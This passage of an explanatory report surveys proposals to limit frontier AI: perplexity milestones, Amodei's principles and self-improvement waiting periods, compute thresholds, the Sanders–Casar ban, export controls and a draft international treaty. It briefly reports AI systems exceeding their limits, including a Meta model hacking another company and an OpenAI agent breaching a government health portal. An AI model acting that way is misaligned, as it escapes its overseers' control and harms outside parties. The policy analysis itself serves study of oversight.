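**The score misses most of the progress between 2023 and late 2025.** Pachocki acknowledges that teaching models to reason step by step makes them far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Mowshowitz sees little difference on the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would therefore have stopped the larger GPT-4.5 but allowed nearly everything else OpenAI released in that time. Yet scores on the ten-domain definition of AGI more than doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

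**Outsiders can't check the figures.** They would need both the model and OpenAI's private code. OpenAI can't simply publish the code, because developers might then train on it, which would lower their models' scores without making the models better in general. The sample is also small. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this. A neutral body could keep a larger secret sample and run every company's models on it, but none does this yet.

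**Nobody knows how low the score can go.** Even a perfect model could not predict all code, so L has a floor above zero. If the floor were 0.6, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the avoidable error. If it were 0.3, the same fall would remove 15%. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, smaller improvements in the score will produce larger gains in ability. If he is right, limits set at even intervals of L would allow a larger jump in ability each time.

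A more basic objection is that intelligence isn't a single quantity. In The Verge's *Why video games and board games aren’t a good measure of AI* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, discussed intelligence as skill at a wide range of tasks and as the ability to adapt to new ones. A model could predict familiar kinds of code extremely well and still adapt badly. Even if perplexity tracks general ability, it doesn't show which dangerous skills a model has. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart, and Pachocki agrees that nobody could have known in advance.

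Perplexity is therefore better suited to triggering closer scrutiny than to proving that a model is safe. A fall to a new low is a good reason to test for abilities that nobody has seen before. A high score is weak evidence of safety, because later training can add so much capability. Direct tests of hacking or biology, however, reveal only the dangers that somebody thought to test for. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other measurements. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic prefers capability tests but has not named a concrete alternative. He wants every frontier developer to publish its models' perplexity. The trend within one company's models would be useful even if nobody could compare it with another's.

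### What Amodei would write into law

Eight days after Pachocki's post, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation on companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, report them as follows:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess a new frontier model when it starts training it and when it starts using it internally, as well as before releasing it. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
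2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test for risks involving biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security. If a risk were unacceptable, the government could block a release, internal use or training, but only through a defined administrative process.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** This is the waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a new model may do AI research. The responsible agency could extend it.
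5. **Safety standards that rise with capability.** The government could block training or deployment if a model reached a given level of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The fifth principle is the closest to a capability threshold in the sense used here. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, describes it as tying the pace of development to progress on safeguards. The second principle lets the government respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when setting thresholds. Under either principle, the government could stop a model before the public saw it.

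Mowshowitz supports risk assessments and testing but asks who would audit them and what would happen after a bad result. He thinks any company could satisfy a paperwork requirement without changing much. He cites Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and kept a separate one for its own use. The power to block training partly answers his question, but it depends on an agency with the expertise and political support to use it.

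### Who would set and enforce each limit

On the day Amodei published his principles, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed OpenAI's proposal for limits on superintelligence. They adopted Pachocki's measure and his emphasis on monitoring, but they also argued for limits because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Altman expects monitoring and alignment to be the constraints in the near term. After that, he wrote in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become.

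Perplexity is a poor measure for that later decision. Language models have been better than people at guessing the next word for years, even when they were much worse at almost everything else. No perplexity score corresponds to human intelligence, so perplexity can't measure how far a model exceeds it.

| Limit | Who sets it | Who checks it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own policy | The company | Mostly the company | The company |
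| Pachocki's perplexity limits | Developers, by agreement | Not specified | Nobody beyond the developers' own commitment |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Developers at first, society later | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amodei's principles | Congress and a regulator | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The government, which could block training, internal use or release |

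Only Amodei's plan has an enforcer outside the industry. His reason is that even if most companies operate safely, one defector could put the public at risk. OpenAI's plan could start sooner because it doesn't need a new law. But developers who agreed not to train past a certain score would have the same antitrust problem as in any other joint slowdown, and a competitor who ignored the agreement would face no penalty.

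The proposals could be combined. Amodei hasn't specified how to measure the capability levels in his fifth principle, and a regulator could use perplexity as one of the measures. Pachocki's milestone could also become a legal condition if somebody defined it. Its definition would matter more than the choice of metric, since a company close to the limit would have reason to argue for a lenient definition.

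### How much a waiting period would slow

Amodei's fourth principle is simpler to apply because no one has to decide how dangerous a model is. Suppose, for illustration, that a company produces a new frontier model every 182 days and each one helps to build the next. If the company had to wait 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, and did no research in the meantime, each cycle would take 257 days. The pace would drop to 182/257, or 71% of normal.

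In practice research would continue, because people and older models could still do it. Let W be the wait in days, and f the speed of research during the wait as a share of its speed with the new model. Then

pace = 182 / (182 + W(1 − f))

| Waiting period | Research stops (f = 0) | Research at 59% speed | Research at 80% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| 60 days | 75% | 88% | 94% |
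| 75 days | 71% | 85% | 92% |
| 90 days | 67% | 83% | 91% |

The 59% comes from Lifland and colleagues' estimate that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Without any AI, the company's researchers would work at 1/1.7, or 59%, of their current speed. During a wait they would still have the previous model, so f is probably higher than that today unless the new model is a huge improvement. A 75-day wait might therefore slow a company by about 10%, and a 14-day trial like Anthropic's might slow it by 2% or 3%.

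The effect would grow if the cycle got shorter or if AI took over more of the research, because the gap between the old model and the new one would then matter more. At the extreme, if each new model had to help build the next, a 14-day wait would allow up to 26 generations a year and a 75-day wait fewer than five, however quickly the models worked. So a waiting period has little effect now, but a long enough one could have a large effect in the situation Amodei fears most. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its trial over time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei describes the trial as a small first step.

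The wait is also meant to give people time to study a new model before it influences the next one. During Anthropic's 14 days, staff can still use the model for safety and security research if the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Two weeks is enough to run a set of tests, but probably not to find a subtle fault, retrain the model and test it again.

The rule's effect depends heavily on which models it covers. Amodei would apply it to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and Anthropic applies its version to models that advance the frontier. A company could avoid the rule by splitting one large improvement into several that were each too small to count as significant. It could also keep adjusting a model and claim that training had not finished. If the rule covered every small improvement, companies would have fewer ways around it but might spend much of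 the year waiting.

Outsiders also could not see whether a company had complied. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly like one where an AI is answering questions about recipes. An embedded evaluator could check the company's records of which models its research teams had used, but only if the company had to keep them and hand them over.

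### What existing laws require

Three laws already overlap with Amodei's first two principles. The **EU's AI Act** requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The act also created an Office of AI Transparency within the state's financial regulator, according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026).

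None of the three requires a developer to get approval before training a model, or expressly allows officials to halt training because the model has become too capable. The EU comes closest, because losing access to its market could make a model unprofitable. But a company that built a model mainly to speed up its own research could keep using it in the United States.

Giving officials the power to stop training would therefore take a new law. In March 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, although an existing agency could take on the work. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan told Stanton that some Republicans may be willing to work with them on AI safety. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding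 a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

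## Limits on computing power, and a legal ban

Officials can find out how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until at least part of the training is done. A limit on computing power can therefore prevent a dangerous model from being created. It can also block harmless models and miss dangerous ones, because computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar use such a limit in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September 2026.

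### Why chips are easier to control than methods

Unlike a better training method, a chip can't be shared for free and used at once by anyone who learns about it. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues made the best-known case for regulating AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They point out that large clusters of chips are detectable. For example, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, draw roughly 140 megawatts, which is more than the power used by 100,000 American homes.

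Governments can also count chips and withhold them from particular buyers, which is easier because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the most advanced factories use.

These advantages fade as training runs get smaller. A few hundred chips fit in an ordinary building, and universities and hospitals have good reasons to own them. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. Compute limits therefore work only as long as dangerous models need very large runs.

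### How to calculate whether a run is over the limit

The rule of thumb for training compute usually calls weights "parameters":

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To predict a token, the model does one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations per weight, which makes six. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

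6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

That is just under a limit of 10²⁵. The developer could use almost 24 trillion tokens before crossing it.

| Training run | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Operations | Over 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

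DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Putting the total into the formula would give 6 × 10²⁵, which would wrongly place the model far over the limit. DeepSeek used V3 to develop the model that rivalled the best American ones in early 2025, so a limit of 10²⁵ on pretraining would not have prevented that model.

An inspector who knows nothing about the model can instead estimate the total number of operations from the hardware. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at most, and large runs typically achieve perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 chips would take 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations.

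Governments already use such thresholds, though mostly to decide who has to meet reporting requirements. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, which triggers testing and reporting duties. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. So does S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, according to the legislation tracker Congress Docket. The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems and recommend a permanent framework for overseeing them. The Congress.wiki copy includes nationalisation among the options to study if superintelligence looks likely.

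### What Sanders and Casar would ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) would do much more with a threshold of 10²⁵. It combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing system.

| Part of the bill | What it applies to | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity | Permanent prohibition, with federal officials supervising the destruction of any such system |
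| Ban on "precursor" traits | AI with any one of six listed traits that "could lead to" superintelligence | Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy it |
| Pause | AI trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Development would stop until a regulator had rules and a review process |
| Licensing | Advanced AI after the pause | Developers would submit plans in advance and need approval before public release |

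The compute figure comes from Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The regulator would be a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of scientific advisers. It would also work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence in other countries, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

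People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that a company given this penalty would lose its charter, dissolve and stop doing business for good.

The sponsors justify these penalties by pointing to systems that have already escaped control. Besides the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, MeriTalk reports that Meta acknowledged one of its models had hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. Some people in the industry agree, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who supports the bill because he thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times'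 *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

But support for slowing down doesn't always extend to this bill. Gary Marcus thinks the United States may need a temporary pause, perhaps for years, and certainly needs an AI agency. He opposes a permanent ban by one country, as he explains in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), which he wrote before the sponsors published the bill's text. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

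The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the government could set up the department. Most of the Department of Homeland Security was in place about three months after its founding law, but mainly because it absorbed existing agencies. Nothing of that size exists for AI. The president would also matter, since he would nominate the department's head. Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. An administration with that view could issue lenient rules and end the pause early.

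Both versions of the bill are in committee and will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. The sponsors could then reintroduce the bill in a Congress that Democrats control. Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that a British bill has the same aim as the American one.

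### Can anyone apply the definition before a system exists?

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary for the 3 September announcement, covered any system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Current models arguably meet that description. The 23 September press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, covers only systems that *exceed* human performance across *most* domains.

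The newer wording is better, but a court would still have to decide how to count domains and, as with any definition of human-level AI, which people to compare the system with. Depending on what it decides, some current models might already meet the definition, or none might. This vagueness is also a legal weakness, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids.

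Even a clear definition would be hard to apply before training. A company planning a training run knows how much compute and data it will use and can often predict the model's perplexity, but it can't reliably predict which abilities the model will have. The definition's second branch, the ability to disempower humanity, is hard to test even in a finished model because a direct test would be unsafe.

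The precursor traits seem intended to solve this problem, since evaluators can test for them well before a system becomes superintelligent. They include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions. But current models already have some of them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, notes that the first trait is the capacity to automate AI research or "greatly accelerate" it. The sponsors' own press release claims that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use.

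Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, and the sponsors want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so they may expect companies to repair existing models rather than destroy them. However, the ban covers possession, so a company that trained a model in good faith and then discovered one of the traits in testing would already possess a prohibited system.

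Prosecutors would still have to prove at least recklessness, which in American criminal law generally means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A developer who thought a training run had a 5% chance of producing a banned trait would not know whether going ahead was a crime. The bill would be easier to apply if it required developers to test a model at set points during training, stop if a banned trait appeared, and report it without penalty.

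The skinny bill would need even more careful drafting. According to Reason, the current text uses "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. A total ban on AI that helps build AI would cover software that companies have used for years. Amodei's proposed waiting period is narrower and would apply to the use of a new model in research.

On 29 September, Trump added to the confusion over terms with an executive order that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and asked for a proposed legal definition. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* notes that the new term covers everything the law already calls AI. The order doesn't change existing statutes, but anyone drafting a ban now has to make clear that it doesn't cover ordinary AI such as spam filters.

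### Why a fixed limit wears out

The compute threshold avoids most of these difficulties because a developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance. But it becomes less effective every year. If algorithmic progress makes training three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today will need only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years (10²⁵ / 3²). The next table shows how this figure changes with the rate of progress, using the lowest and highest annual estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, as well as the historical average for pretraining.

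| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²² |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.0 × 10²⁰ |

The five-year figures are extrapolations, and the lowest is hard to believe. Progress under a cap might also be slower than the historical average, because some methods help mainly in larger runs. Still, at the threefold rate, a run that needs 10,000 H100s for about a month would need only about 1,000 two years later. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost would fall from about $14 million to $1.5 million. Many more organisations could afford the run, and inspectors would find it harder to detect.

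Regulators can lower the threshold as training methods improve. S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced system, subject to Congress's approval. But a lower threshold would also apply to developers who use older methods to build weaker models. Two training runs of 2 × 10²⁴ operations can produce very different models, and the operation count doesn't show which is more dangerous.

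A model can often solve harder problems by writing out more reasoning before it answers. A 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token it writes, so 100,000 tokens of reasoning take 100 times as much compute as 1,000. None of this compute counts as training, so a developer could get a more capable system without crossing a training-compute threshold by having the same model write more reasoning or by running thousands of copies at once.

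**Reinforcement learning.** Legislators can count reinforcement learning toward the total, as California did in SB 53. Developers could still do a lot of it under the limit. The model in the worked example has about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations left before it reaches 10²⁵. If generating a token and then learning from it takes about eight operations per parameter, the developer could train on 6.6 trillion tokens of the model's own attempts, or 660 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each.

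Legislators would also have to decide which training computation counts toward the limit. Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model that used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and adds a tiny amount of training. If the law counts only the new training, the start-up can use a model far above the limit, but if it counts the original training too, the start-up breaks the law before it does any training of its own. Distillation is even harder to regulate, because the smaller model benefits from the larger one's training without repeating it.

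**Training across many sites.** Some rules apply to buildings instead of models. A 2023–24 Senate bill (text on GovInfo) defined a "covered data center" as machines in one place with a maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations. If that means operations per second, as in similar rules, it equals about 100,000 H100s. A site just below that size could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about three days.

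Developers can also divide a training run between several smaller sites. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange updates constantly. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, which lets separate groups of chips train on their own for long stretches and then combine their results. In tests on small models, it worked as well as ordinary training with about 500 times less communication. The following year the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents. That run used about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the bill's threshold, so distributed training at the frontier was still unproven. A law that adds up compute across all of a developer's sites would in principle cover such runs, but inspectors would need to know about every site.

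### Withholding chips from rivals

Export controls also restrict this hardware, but to slow a competitor instead of the whole field. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Such restrictions are part of Amodei's plan to preserve the American lead.

In theory the effect could be large. Suppose that controls cut the growth of a rival's training compute from fivefold to twofold a year, while its methods still improve threefold. Its progress would drop to 66% of normal (ln 6 / ln 15), so it would fall about four months further behind each year, or about a year over three years. Yet in early 2026, more than three years after the controls began, Epoch AI put the average gap since 2023 at only seven months. The real effect was probably weaker than this, though Chinese companies also learned from American models,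 which may have hidden some of the controls' effect.

The controls have still hampered Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for his company, but money was not. Chinese factories can't easily fill the gap because they can't buy ASML's best machines. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia makes.

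But companies found ways around the rules. Nvidia designed the H800 to stay within the original limits. The US government extended the limits to cover the H800 in October 2023, but many of the chips had already reached China, and DeepSeek used 2,048 of them to train V3, which it released in late 2024. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. American policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

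Two groups of bills would tighten enforcement. The Chip Security Act would require controlled chips to report their location. One method is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. This can show that a chip isn't in Beijing, but not who is renting it or what they are using it for.

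Sponsors of the AI OVERWATCH Act want Congress to be able to review and block licences to sell advanced chips, much as it reviews arms sales. LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists the Senate version as a bipartisan bill that went to the Banking Committee on 30 April. Like the Sanders–Casar bill, it will lapse in January if Congress doesn't pass it.

Opponents of export controls argue that they speed up China's production of its own chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about 50%. Nvidia loses sales under the controls, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the argument is plausible, because a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which uses the revenue to develop better chips.

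But China was already spending heavily on chip independence before 2022, so lifting the controls would not end the effort. It would also give Chinese developers more compute immediately, while the benefit of weakening Huawei would take years to arrive, which makes lifting them a bad choice for someone who expects dangerous AI in 2027. The objection to the controls is much stronger if dangerous AI is expected in the 2040s, because China would have time to build a complete supply chain that no foreign government could cut off. Controls on chip-making machines are easier to defend in both cases, since they directly hold back China's production of substitute chips.

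### What limits on data centres slow

Many Americans have voted on AI infrastructure, though not on AI research. According to a count Landes cites, the November 2026 midterms included roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres, and about 33 restrictive ones passed. Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services.

A town that refuses a data centre slows the growth of compute a little, if the developer can't quickly find another site. If refusals across the country reduced the growth of the world's AI computing capacity from 3.3-fold to threefold a year, and methods kept improving threefold a year, overall progress would be about 96% as fast as it would otherwise have been (ln 9 / ln 9.9). Local limits don't affect data centres that already exist, and a company short of chips can divert some from serving customers before it cuts back on training.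 Local limits also apply to a new data centre whether it would train frontier models, store photographs or run a hospital's software.

Sanders proposed a national version in March 2026. His Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would ban building or expanding AI data centres until Congress passed rules on safety, jobs, utility costs, pollution and labour standards, according to Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026). The bill had no cosponsors in April. *Section by Section* (2026), which summarises the bill, begins with warnings from Musk and Amodei about AI in general, so the bill's purpose goes well beyond electricity costs.

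A national moratorium would be harder to avoid than local ones, but companies could still build abroad, where American inspectors might have less access. They could also replace the chips in their existing buildings with newer ones that do more operations with the same electricity.

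## Agreements between countries, and how they could be checked

No agreement between governments yet limits how capable an AI model may be or how fast companies may improve one. The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents. Britain hopes the G20 group of large economies will adopt safety principles in November 2027. Researchers have designed much stricter schemes, but these would work only if each country could tell what the others' computers were doing.

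### What the United States and China have agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI between the United States and China, and these began in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. No more talks were held for over two years, a gap that Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls remarkable given how fast AI was advancing. Trump and Xi revived the idea in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session in September, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The session was part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

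On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue with China "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares this with the Chinese government's version, which is almost identical but refers to AI where the White House writes "Super Intelligence". Neither text sets any limits, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

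A working channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If an American agent did the same to a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, doubts that Washington would have a good way to prove otherwise. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel.

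Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that the two had not discussed what "minimum" meant. BigGo Finance's headline, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), overstates what he said. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. Biden and Xi had reached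 a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024.

The two governments scheduled another round of the dialogue for 27 November. Bessent had said beforehand he expected them to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### What China says it wants

Chinese officials emphasise human control and equal participation. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Three days earlier, a journalist asked foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. She replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity, and that nobody should divide the field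 by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles (Zeng, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026).

*玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, describes a more specific agenda. The two countries would define a "major risk" and decide which model behaviour counts as serious loss of control. They would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would happen to a side that failed to report them. It also calls for more countries to have a say. The deadlines and consequences would make this reporting channel much stricter than anything either government has announced.

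These statements leave room for safety rules but include no call for slower development. According to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump claimed before the September summit that China, like him, wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Xi didn't put it that way. China also objects to American chip controls, which the United States tightened three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so it would be hard to persuade Beijing to accept an agreement that kept those controls while limiting Chinese training runs.

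### The British proposal

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the G20 summit that Britain will host on 27–28 November 2027. The four safeguards he proposes are human control, transparency from developers about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He cited a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

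Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* notes that the compact is still only a British proposal and doesn't aim to stop AI development. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a summary of Politico's reporting, says the compact would need American and Chinese approval and that few people know what form it will take. It adds that officials talk of starting with a "coalition of the willing". Without the two largest AI powers, such a coalition would cover few frontier developers, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

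In 2023, 28 countries including the United States and China endorsed Britain's Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the risks of frontier AI and the need for international action, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI*. The American position has since hardened. The United States stayed away from the 2025 G20 summit and declined to join its declaration, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. Trump now says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

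| Arrangement | What it commits governments to do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue | Exchange views | Any limit on AI |
| US–China incident channel | Set up a means of contact | A definition of "incident" and a duty to report one |
| Understanding on military AI | Keep a person involved in major operations, by Bessent's account | A published text and any way to check |
| Manchester Compact | Nothing yet | A text and signatories |

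If the forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right, the Manchester summit may come after the event it is meant to prepare for. Burnham himself said the world could not wait until then. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The most detailed draft of such a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped dangerous advances but let people keep using today's AI.

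The draft agreement would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024. For further training of an existing model, the limit would be 10²³. Developers could carry out training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations if they declared them and accepted monitoring. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect.

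**Monitoring.** Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it in a monitored facility. The threshold is this low because even 16 H100s could reach the draft's computing limits if they ran long enough. At 40% of their top speed, they do about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, in 18 days and the 10²⁴ limit in five years. If methods kept improving threefold a year, though, after two years the same chips could match today's 10²⁴ model in about 200 days, so the draft restricts research as well as chips.

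**Enforcement.** Coalition members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, by sabotaging or attacking the facilities involved. They could respond the same way if a country that never joined broke the rules.

The research ban is the weakest part. A better training method can begin as a few lines of mathematics, which satellites cannot detect. Officials would also have to judge which papers brought superintelligence closer. In the United States, a ban on publishing such work would face a serious free-speech challenge. The cluster limit would put many university laboratories under international monitoring. An inspectorate with this much power could also abuse it, for example by spying on companies or protecting the position of the leading countries.

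Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for the agreement, and that new ways of developing AI could make it less effective. They think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. Their claim is more believable for giant training runs than for secret improvements to existing models.

### A threat to sabotage

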